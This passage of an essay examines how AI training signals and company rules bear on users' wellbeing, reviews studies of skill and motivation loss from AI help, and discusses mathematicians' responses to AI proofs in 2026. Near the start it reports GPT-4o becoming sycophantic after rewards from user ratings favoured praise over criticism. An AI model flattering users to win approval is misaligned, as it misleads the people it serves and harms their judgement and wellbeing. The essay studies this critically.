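A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the novelist asks about a dull chapter, and the model can either criticize it or praise it. The main signal gives criticism 8 and praise 5, while the signal from user ratings gives criticism 3 and praise 9. (OpenAI published no such figures, so these are invented.)

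| Weight on user ratings | Criticism | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Once user ratings have more than a third of the weight, training favours praise, even though the main signal still scores criticism higher by as much as before.

OpenAI did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so it is unclear from its account how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, preferences between versions and patterns of use. The company's standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

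In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A hedonist could welcome that change. Someone who quits her job because a chatbot cheered her on may be thrilled that evening and miserable for the next year, so momentary approval is a bad proxy for both her total lifetime pleasure and her growth. The episode is therefore not evidence for a process view over a state view. An AI that wrote the novelist's book for her would still score full marks on long-term satisfaction, provided she stayed pleased.

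### Whether people come back

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It added that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. But OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes to show that ChatGPT is useful.

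Whether someone did what she came for is a desire-satisfaction standard, and a fairly good one. A finished synopsis meets it if the novelist came to get one written, but if she came to learn how to write one, only learning does. OpenAI doesn't explain how it finds out what people came for or whether they got it.

Whether people return is much easier to record, but using it to judge their wellbeing resembles the economist's habit of inferring wellbeing from choices. The novelist might return every day because her writing is improving, or because she no longer trusts herself to write a paragraph without help. If the coaching worked well enough, she might stop coming. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, describe an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which people used more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic chatbots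 were more likely to return to them but ended up less satisfied with their in-person social lives.

It is unclear how much retention shapes ChatGPT's behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimize responses for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This is a statement of intent, and someone still has to decide which time is beneficial. Even if retention is never part of the training reward, it could influence which version OpenAI releases, because the company looks at usage patterns when it tests a new version on users.

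### Finished tasks

A program can check some of an AI's work by running its code against a set of tests or comparing its answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. This avoids rewarding flattery, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

Developers can reward an AI for sound intermediate steps as well as for the final result, which makes the reward depend on a process. But the process is the AI's, so the AI can earn a perfect score for every line of a proof that a student copies out without reading.

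*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to paid work by measuring how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

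The score depends only on what the AI delivers. That makes sense for a test of automation, since someone who pays for an animated advertisement usually wants the advertisement, not lessons in animation. Using the index to measure benefit would amount to adopting a desire-satisfaction view in which the client's brief specifies the desire. The index can't cover a client who wants to become a better animator, because no file the AI could deliver would fulfil that aim. It also leaves out the professional who would otherwise have done the job, for whom the work might have been an achievement as well as a source of income.

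The index is a test, so a high score doesn't show what developers rewarded in training. But companies publish such scores when they launch a model, which gives them a reason to build systems that finish the whole job. No equally prominent score measures whether a system leaves a client needing less help next time.

### Written rules of conduct

Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) is a long list of instructions ranked by authority. OpenAI's highest-level rules override everything else, followed by instructions from developers who build products on its models, and then those from users. Most of the instructions are defaults that a user or developer can change.

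OpenAI asks the assistant to consider how to help users with their long-term goals, but forbids it to pursue goals that their instructions don't state or imply. For example, it may suggest ways to talk to a difficult colleague, but it must not message the colleague on its own initiative. OpenAI also tells the assistant to assume, unless there is evidence against it, that users have a weak preference for self-actualization and the pursuit of truth. The assistant treats these apparent process values as a guess about what the user wants, and the user's instructions override that guess, so if the novelist asks for a finished chapter, the default is to write it.

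In one *Model Spec* example, a developer has told a maths tutoring assistant to give a ninth-grade pupil hints instead of solutions, and the pupil orders it to ignore this and solve the problem. The assistant should keep guiding her because the developer's instruction outranks hers. This protects her effort, but the same ranking would have supported giving full solutions if the developer had asked for them.

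ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students step by step instead of answering quickly, began in a similar way. OpenAI explained in *Introducing study mode* that the mode ran on special instructions and that the company planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. At that stage, students were using a model trained on the usual signals and instructed to act like a tutor.

Another part of the *Model Spec* does go beyond what users want. A rule that neither users nor developers can override forbids the assistant to form a relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire" for meaningful human contact. The assistant therefore may not talk a lonely man out of wanting friends. This fits an objective list view better than a simple desire-satisfaction view, which has trouble with manipulated desires. According to the same part of the document, the assistant should help users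 build tools for handling their own lives instead of making decisions for them. When someone asks whether to leave her boyfriend, the recommended response helps her think about what has changed. Here OpenAI comes close to a process view, since it treats making the decision as something the user should do herself.

OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it added principles for users under 18 in December 2025, and in August 2026 made further changes concerning teenagers, false premises and the limits of what the assistant can do.

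Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026 version) deals with reliance more directly. Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, and accepts reliance that she would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve. For the novelist, this would favour coaching if she wanted to become a better writer, and might favour a finished draft if she only wanted the book. This is still a desire-satisfaction view, but it is based on what she would want after thinking it over, and it makes room for activity and growth when she values them.

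These documents state aims, which become training signals only when someone turns them into ratings or examples. In constitutional AI, one method that Laukkonen and colleagues describe, a model criticizes its own responses against written principles, and developers use the results as training data. The model can assess a response but can't observe how it affects the user over the following years. A principle about long-term flourishing therefore becomes a judgement about whether a response looks good for someone in the long term.

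OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't always follow its rules. Training can lag behind revisions to the rules, and a model may give the right responses in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. When OpenAI tested its models on scenarios drawn from the whole document, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. A small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. The overall figures don't separately measure how well the models follow the few rules about autonomy and relationships, and compliance with a rule isn't evidence that users benefit from it.

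### Scoring models for flourishing

Flourishing benchmarks are meant to measure benefit more broadly. Hilliard and colleagues asked 28 language models 1,229 questions about seven areas of life, including relationships, character, health and finances. Other language models judged many of the answers. The overall score is a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. With only two areas, scores of 90 and 40 would have an ordinary average of 65 but a geometric mean of √(90 × 40) = 60. The best model scored 72 out of 100.

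The benchmark comes closest to an objective list view because it covers several goods and does not let one fully compensate for another. But it scores text, so a model can do well on relationships by writing sensible advice about a quarrel, whether or not anyone follows the advice or makes up with a friend. Ruan and colleagues make a similar criticism, that such work evaluates what models write and does not yet connect it to social outcomes.

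They propose measuring people instead, using questionnaires and records of behaviour and circumstances to estimate how much an AI system changes people's flourishing compared with what would have happened without it. They would then weigh that change against its drawbacks and risks, with safeguards so that a gain in one area can't hide serious harm in another. They have not tested this in a field trial, and they say it is not ready to serve as a reward function.

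Measuring people's lives would be much better than grading answers, but it wouldn't by itself favour a process view. Ruan and colleagues define flourishing as a state, as Hilliard and colleagues do, and represent it as a set of scores. An AI could raise the novelist's sense of purpose, and with it her score, by convincing her that she had written a book.

Few studies make even the simpler comparison between people who use chatbots and people who don't. Ruan and colleagues found relatively little research that estimates how chatbot use affects mental health and flourishing. One randomized trial they describe compared talking to a chatbot with typing to it, but had no group that didn't use a chatbot.

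## What happens to skill and motivation when AI supplies the result

Many studies have tested what people can do on their own after an AI has helped them. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates two quantities that are easy to confuse. One is the output a person produces with the AI, such as an essay or a working program. The other is the change in her unaided ability:

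change in unaided ability = ability after using the AI − ability before

Both terms on the right come from tests without the AI. Companies that run chatbots can observe millions of outputs, but they rarely test users this way. The two quantities can move in opposite directions, because practice that feels harder often produces more lasting learning.

### Learning with the answer at hand

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

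Programmers with the assistant scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs, possibly because those programmers had less practice fixing errors. In screen recordings, the median programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them, while the median programmer with AI ran into one. Programmers with AI weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

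People used the same assistant in very different ways:

| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
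| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own methods, so the more curious programmers may have asked more questions. The comparison between participants with and without the assistant is stronger because they were randomly assigned. But it covers about an hour's work on a library that they didn't need for their jobs.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of an AI chatbot in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some had only their textbooks and notes, some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a version designed to give hints instead of solutions.

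Practice grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot than with textbooks alone, and 127% higher with the tutor. When the pupils then worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the textbook group. The test came in the same session as the practice, so the study didn't measure how long the loss lasted. The tutor relied on hints that teachers had written, so pupils might not do as well with a chatbot that is only told to act as a tutor.

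Pupils who used the tutor more than doubled their practice grades but did not learn detectably more than pupils with a textbook. Even with this tool, which did no harm and is usually presented as the experiment's success, improvement in practice was a poor guide to what pupils had learned.

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) covers a much longer period, with up to 30 months of records for 26,811 secondary pupils in a Chinese county. The study measured how pupils' results changed after they started using AI, with pupils who never used it as a comparison group. After about six months, the AI users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%.

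About four fifths of the pupils who used AI seem to have had it do their homework, since they finished faster than the fastest pupils without AI and still got high marks. Most of the loss occurred in this group. AI users who spent as long on homework as everyone else lost little.

These pupils chose whether to use AI and reported their own starting dates. A pupil who loses interest in school might take up AI and stop revising in the same month, so AI might not be the cause of the lower scores. Strömberg and colleagues reply that the two groups had nearly identical exam scores beforehand, and that the scores of pupils without AI hardly ever fell by 20%. That makes a real effect likely, but the long-term estimates are less certain because few pupils had used AI for at least two years. Those pupils scored an estimated 18% lower on the college entrance exam and 24% lower on the high-school one.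 Averaged over all AI users, the estimated loss on these exams was between 5% and 7%.

### Results that point the other way

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that ordinary chatbots helped students learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. All the students then took a test without AI. Those who could use AI for the essay task averaged 63%, compared with 56% for the others (a difference of 0.27 standard deviations). About three quarters of this advantage remained a week later. The students who could use AI also rated the work 13% more enjoyable than the others did.

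The immediate test had only five questions, and students in the AI group broke its rules more often, though Contractor and Reyes calculate that the rule-breaking explains at most a modest part of the gain. How the students used AI probably matters more. More of them asked it to explain concepts (57%) than to draft text (31%). Those who mainly had it write for them produced somewhat better essays that day, but their advantage had disappeared a week later, when they had to write alone.

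Tools made for teaching have also done well. In one trial that Fan describes, 968 people practised empathic conversation, doing all the talking themselves while an AI assessed and coached them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students* reports a pilot in which students prepared better work with a chatbot built around their course (10.3 against 9.4 out of 12). They also scored slightly higher on a later test of what they remembered, but that test was out of only 2 points and the difference could be due to chance.

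Some students may also benefit more than others. Lehmann (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, found no significant overall effect of chatbots on learning in two experiments, but found that chatbots widened the gap between students who already knew a lot and those who knew little. The gains that Contractor and Reyes measured likewise tended to be larger among students with better grades.

### Which parts of the work the AI removes

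Someone learning to program has to decide what to try, write it, notice that it has failed and work out why. An assistant that returns finished code can remove all of these steps, while one that explains a concept leaves most of them to the learner. This would explain why the same chatbot can help one person learn and hinder another. People seem to learn from the thinking rather than the typing, since in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, those who retyped the AI's code did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it.

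More effort isn't always better, though. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which some received specific directions for improving their work and others received only questions meant to make them reflect. Students given directions had about three times the odds of revising. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the questions, which suggests that a tutor who gives no answers may leave a student with nothing to think about.

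The explanation fits the evidence well, but nobody has established it. Researchers have randomly assigned people to different tools, but have only observed how much thinking they did. People who ask the AI for explanations may be more motivated to learn, and might have done well with any tool.

Most of these experiments also used GPT-4 or GPT-4o in a chat window. Current agents can carry out a whole project from one instruction, which leaves the user much less to do. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss of skill with such tools.

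*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* concludes that people who play a passive part in the early creative stages can end up less satisfied and produce worse work, and that stronger writers may suffer more from being left out. An AI that plans the novelist's plot and leaves her to write it up could therefore be worse for her than one that writes up a plot she planned.

### Skills people already have

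During a colonoscopy, doctors can use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Randomized trials have consistently found that it helps them detect more adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*. The benefit may be smaller in everyday practice, where more recent studies have cast doubt on it, as *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports.

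*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of how such doctors performed without the AI. The study compared the work of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 procedures afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

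These were different patients at different times of year, and no comparison group went without AI throughout, so something else may have caused the fall. The review found no other study that measured the effect directly. If the effect is real, it occurred even though the AI had taken over little of the work, since the doctors still guided the instrument and watched the screen. Perhaps they came to search less carefully because they expected a prompt, but the study did not measure how carefully they searched.

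Lost practice can also harm other people, as it would have harmed these patients. FutureEd reports a similar worry about teaching. In a draft study, teachers' use of AI harmed their students' results, most of all where the teachers were already weak. The study's lead author, Alp Sungu, suggests that teachers were delegating work they should have done themselves.

### Wanting to do the work

People may lose the motivation to use a skill even if they keep the skill itself. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes four experiments by Suqing Wu and colleagues with about 3,500 people. Some used ChatGPT for one task, such as drafting an email or a performance review, and then did another without it. Others did both tasks unaided. When the ChatGPT users switched to working without it, they reported an 11% drop in intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own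 sake) and a 20% rise in boredom. Their better performance with AI did not carry over to the next task.

Wu and colleagues think people felt less in charge of the work and so less connected to it. Another possible explanation is the contrast in pace. If mood depends on progress relative to expectations, as Carver and Scheier propose, someone who has just finished an email in seconds will find the normal pace disappointing. Either way, these are people's own reports about short tasks that someone else set, so they may not apply to someone writing a book they have wanted to write for years.

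*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help at first improved results on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. Afterwards, participants did worse without it and were more likely to quit. Fan puts the drop in performance at about 0.42 standard deviations, concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Liu suggests that people learn to expect immediate answers from AI and so get less experience of working through difficulties. The trials are good evidence that people persisted less, but weaker evidence for this explanation.

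Getting a friend to understand you also takes effort. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 592 people discuss a personal problem with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot then expected to need slightly more effort (0.18 standard deviations) to make a friend, partner or relative understand. They were also more inclined to feel they had talked about the problem enough.

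In the three-week trial of 1,364 people, social satisfaction was slightly lower with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). People with the sycophantic chatbot spent just as much time with others and felt no less understood by them, but the chatbot now seemed nearly as understanding as the people they knew. When 500 other people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one.

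These effects are small, and people who expect a conversation to be hard work may not find it so. The researchers also chose topics on which validation was likely to be unwise, such as neglecting sleep. Although the trial included people with no chatbot, Ruan and colleagues point out that its main results compare one chatbot with another. Those results are better evidence about flattery than about whether talking to an AI is worse than not talking to one.

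### What a lost skill costs

On a state view, losing a skill is bad for a person only because of its consequences, such as a failed exam or boredom. If the AI is always available and always works, a pupil who never learns algebra may lose very little. On a process view, the loss can be bad in itself, because working out the algebra would have been part of what was good for her. The experiments can't settle this disagreement because they measure later performance and feelings, which people on both sides have reasons to care about.

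A test of skill doesn't measure what a process theorist values, either. An evening spent puzzling over a proof might be good for a student even if she has forgotten the proof a month later and her score is no higher. A student can also score higher while doing less of the activity. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the undergraduates with AI spent about as long on the work as the others, but they spent 12% less of their time writing and 10% more reading and searching. That change is good for someone who wants to understand gene editing, but it could be a loss for someone who wants to spend her time writing, even though she learned more and enjoyed it.

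The Chinese homework records show that output can improve while the activity behind it declines. A developer who judged an AI by those pupils' homework would have seen marks rise for six months and then stay high. Over the same months, most of the pupils using it did much less of the work themselves, and their exam results got worse.

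## Mathematicians after AI began proving major theorems

A pupil who lets an AI do her algebra misses some practice at finding answers that other people already know. Research mathematicians look for answers that nobody has yet, and in 2026 AI systems began to find those too, faster than mathematicians could read them.

In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, with an equation short enough for a tweet (Howlett, *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, 2026). On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar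 prize. At the start of the year, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven (Pagel, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, 2026).

The largest batch of results came on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. OpenAI reported full solutions to 63% of these and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Of the 372 results, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An average result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

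According to Leech and colleagues, the release included proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI models rank highest. In a December review of the year, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) found no precedent for it in the history of science.

### The theorem, the understanding and the search

Mathematicians might have been striving for the theorems themselves, for human understanding of why they are true, or for the activity of finding them out. In the past they rarely had to choose. Hart (2026), in *Reports of my death have been exaggerated*, credits the mathematician Terence Tao with the explanation that even if proving theorems had been the only goal, teaching and explaining would have served it by producing more people who could prove them. AI makes it possible to have the theorems without the human understanding or the activity of finding them out.

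| What mattered | An AI publishes a proof nobody can follow | The AI also explains the proof well |
|---|---|---|
| Having the theorem | Achieved | Achieved |
| People understanding why it is true | Not achieved | Achieved, for those who study it |
| Searching for a proof that nobody has | Over, for this theorem | Over, for this theorem |

The best-known argument for understanding comes from the mathematician William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) quotes him on the four-colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a huge computer calculation, and a controversy followed. Thurston thought this was because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true and the calculation didn't help them. He thought doubts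 about the proof had little to do with it. He compared the situation to beginners with computers who print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find that they didn't really want the list.

If truth were all that mattered, a second proof of a known theorem would be pointless, yet mathematicians often look for one. In Avigad's example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares. This happens whenever two such numbers are multiplied, and school algebra is enough to prove it:

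(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can check this by multiplying out, but it looks like a coincidence. The second proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1, and defines the norm of such a number as a² + b². The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so the formula just describes how these numbers multiply. For instance, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, and 4² + 7² = 65 = 5 × 13. Both proofs establish the theorem, but the second also gives the reader an idea that is useful throughout number theory.

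Avigad proposes that understanding a piece of mathematics means having the abilities needed to reason with it, such as justifying each step, recognizing where a method applies, and finding similar proofs. Understanding is then a state, like having a skill, so a state view of value can count it as a good. An AI that taught well could help people acquire it. Someone who agrees with Aristotle that abilities matter mainly in use would add that mathematicians should keep reasoning.

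Avigad's account of understanding doesn't require a human being, since he deliberately sets aside whether the abilities involved belong to a student, a research community or a neural network. If understanding is valuable wherever it occurs, an AI that reasons well about number theory already provides some of that value. Thurston needed the further premise that *people* should understand, which he openly adopted by measuring success by whether mathematics helps people think.

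AI proofs have a mixed record by that measure. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard relays an example from the Fields Medallist Peter Scholze about elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation. A curve's rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. The earlier record curve, of rank 29, came with a geometric explanation, but the newer ones of rank 30 and 31 came only with equations, and Scholze thought mathematicians hadn't really learned anything from them.

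An AI found a counterexample to a famous conjecture about distances between points, and within a week human mathematicians had used the ideas behind it to settle an unrelated question, the sum-product problem. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University described this in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), a panel discussion recorded in July, and said he hoped for a golden age of learning from such proofs.

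### What mathematicians think they have lost

Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, told about 150 people at Berkeley that students might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes an angry audience that kept interrupting, and a wider mood of grief, confusion and fear. It quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect to ever again prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it".

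Aaronson can still prove and understand theorems, so the loss he expects is that he will no longer be needed. A desire theorist can explain why that is a loss if Aaronson wanted to be needed. An account of achievement that counts the value of the product can also explain it, because a proof adds less if the world already has it or could get it for a few hundred dollars.

Other mathematicians regret losing the search itself. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Nicholas Williams holds that the end goal must be human understanding, but finds the change sad for people who like solving problems. Henry Wilton calls open problems a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or even centuries, which gave them long-term goals and a way to judge their progress. If only the answers mattered, using up these problems would be no loss, so the complaint depends on a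 process view of value, or at least on the view that pursuing these goals reliably led to something good.

The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members promise not to publish AI-generated work, objected that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, makes fun of this by imagining G. H. Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan, the self-taught genius who sent him unexpected formulas. His point is fair, since any mathematician who solves a problem takes it away from everyone else working on it, and nobody used to count that as a wrong. But the scale has changed, because 372 results in a day can cover most of what someone had hoped to work on, while one gifted rival leaves plenty for other people to do. One group theorist found almost all the major open problems of his field on the list of results.

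In Windows on Theory's *Math after AI*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak recalls that his favourite activity was to stare at a blank sheet of paper and think. He believes nobody would stay in mathematics without finding the process satisfying, and he feels both excitement and grief about AI. A hedonist can agree with all this, because satisfaction may be what makes the process worthwhile. Barak goes further when he calls curiosity-driven science good in itself, but he could mean the knowledge, the curiosity or the work. He rejects an AI-free future for academic mathematics because anyone who cares about its applications will want the discoveries AI makes possible.

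Buzzard is excited about the future of his field, although he says Anthropic recently beat him to a goal in his work on Fermat's Last Theorem. He also defends Thurston's view against the charge that mathematicians invented it to save face. He argues that experts have long known that prize-winning results bring new understanding as well as a theorem. Someone who values both can welcome AI proofs, as long as people can learn from them. This position is compatible with a process view of value but doesn't require one.

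Bessis, who left research to found a machine-learning company, gives the most detailed account of how theorems became a proxy for understanding in *The fall of the theorem economy*. He thinks the real product of mathematics was always concepts and understanding, which are hard to measure. Hard theorems were a good proxy because people could rarely prove one without inventing new concepts. His best-known result, the solution of a classical conjecture, depended on definitions that he considers the better work. AI has broken this link by proving theorems without producing concepts that people can use. In April he imagined an AI company announcing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year. The actual proof came seven months later and was 17 million lines long.

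After what felt like a stroke of genius, Bessis discovered that his new idea was essentially the same as an existing construction in a distant branch of mathematics. Two decades later, he still regards this as the high point of his career and doesn't much care whether the idea was original. A view that values only new theorems can't explain his attitude, but one that values understanding or the search can, and a hedonist would point to the thrill.

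Hart compares mathematics to climbing a mountain, where taking a helicopter to the top misses the point, and to painting, which survived the camera. She also values mathematics as training in careful thought. The climbing comparison depends on the effort view or something like it, whereas training can be useful on any view. The comparison is also imperfect, because a published proof changes the problem for everyone who knows it exists, while a helicopter flight leaves the mountain as hard to climb as before.

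In *Disgusted by AI?*, Zibrowius (2026) calls talk of shared understanding and personal growth a "feel-good fairy-tale". He argues that mathematicians have always cared most about being first to a result, and that they win jobs and grants for new theorems rather than for better explanations of old ones. He describes an eminent colleague who worked through the summer holidays to publish a construction that had come from an AI model, for fear that someone else would ask the model the same question. He thinks AI companies have merely taken the existing culture to its extreme, and that mathematicians dislike the result.

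Hart supports part of the charge. She estimates that twenty years ago most people in mathematics departments looked down on exposition, and she is amused by the recent converts. But a profession's rewards are weak evidence of what makes its members' lives go well. A publisher pays a novelist for the finished book, but she may have written it because she loved writing. Bessis's account also explains the rewards without assuming that priority was what mattered, since a university has to judge people by something it can check. Still, the colleague's lost summer suggests that some people end up wanting the proxy for its own sake. For them, AI mainly threatens a desire for recognition, which has little to do with the process view.

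These losses are hard to separate because prestige, salaries and the search for proofs all depended on the same open problems. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, worries on the Quanta Magazine panel that people are already using AI as a pretext to cut graduate places and research funding. Avigad wrote in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026) that the future feels dangerously uncertain to students and early-career researchers. A student who fears never getting a job would be anxious even if she disliked proving theorems.

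People whose incomes are safe are a better test of whether the grief is only about money. Bessis gave up his academic career years ago, yet he is sad that the way of life he left may end. That suggests the grief isn't only about money, but it is one man's testimony. The published reactions come from people who chose to write, often within days of the news. Nobody knows how they will feel in five years, since people adapt at least partly to many changes.

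Mathematicians are also an unusual group, because there are few of them and the luckiest have secure jobs doing what they would gladly do anyway. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Howlett that what happens to them may be an early warning for other professions. He may be right about what AI will be able to do, but someone who works mainly for the pay would have different things to lose.

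### Why Go and chess survived

Go players went through something similar ten years earlier. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol astonished the commentators. Dean recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) that AlphaGo's engineers put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000, and that Lee called the program creative. Lee retired three years later.

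Most people kept playing Go and chess after computers surpassed the best human players. A 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong program to help evaluate more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. The professionals made better decisions after superhuman AI arrived, and they tried new moves more often. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and twenty-five years later Chess.com passed 100 million registered members. Many of those accounts are surely idle, and the pandemic and a popular television series brought in many new players, but strong computers evidently didn't put people off. Neither the study nor the membership count measures whether professionals enjoy their games as much as they used to.

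djbinder explains why mathematics may not recover in the same way. Go is a contest between people, who can go on competing however strong the machines become, while mathematics is cumulative, and a theorem stays proved. A chess player's goal is to beat the person across the board, and a computer can't do that for her, because a win with its help would be cheating. Tomorrow's game is a new one. A mathematician who wants to find out something that nobody knows has a goal that a machine can reach first, and then nobody can reach it again.

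Mathematicians could respond by making their work more like a game, as people do in Bernard Suits's utopia. The Association for Human Mathematics already has an "AI-free" option, under which members give up AI in their research. Members have other motives too, such as concern about what AI may do to humanity, but the option works like a rule of a game because it forbids the most efficient way to do the work. Two chess players can make their game fair by agreeing not to use computers, but if a mathematician gives up AI, someone who still uses it can solve her problem first.

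Janna Levin, a host of the Quanta Magazine panel, once worked out a black-hole solution to Einstein's equations that other people had found long before, and she remembers it as a great moment in her life. She could avoid looking at their answer. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields Medallist on the same panel, said he arrived at graduate school among people much better at mathematics than he was and was happy to spend his life on it anyway. Neither needed to be the best, but Venkatesh's classmates left him plenty to discover, and a machine that kept improving might not.

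New problems may help, since mathematicians also invent the questions. The October release also left about nine tenths of OpenAI's 4,000 problems unsolved. At the pace of 2026, however, this is little reassurance to someone planning a forty-year career.

Understanding is in a better position because, like playing chess, it is something each person has to do for themselves. An AI can prove a theorem and explain the proof, but each person still has to follow the explanation. Kontorovich tells his students that nobody gets stronger by using a forklift to lift weights at the gym. A mathematician who mainly wanted to understand prime numbers has as much to do as ever, and perhaps a better teacher, but one who wanted to be the first to see why the Riemann hypothesis is true has lost that chance.

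## What a powerful optimizer would do under each view

The companies involved in AI mathematics in 2026 were aiming at proofs, so any effects on mathematicians' lives were side effects. An AI whose objective was someone's wellbeing would change that person's life on purpose, and how it did so would depend on the view of wellbeing its objective was based on. The novelist's AI, for example, can give her the feeling of having written a novel, give her a finished novel, coach her while she writes one, or secretly arrange setbacks and help so that she struggles and then triumphs.

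### Scoring the four options

Here are some invented figures for five years, with her pleasure in each year on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Option | Pleasure in years 1 to 5 | Total pleasure | Skilled hours | Change from first year to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induced feeling | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
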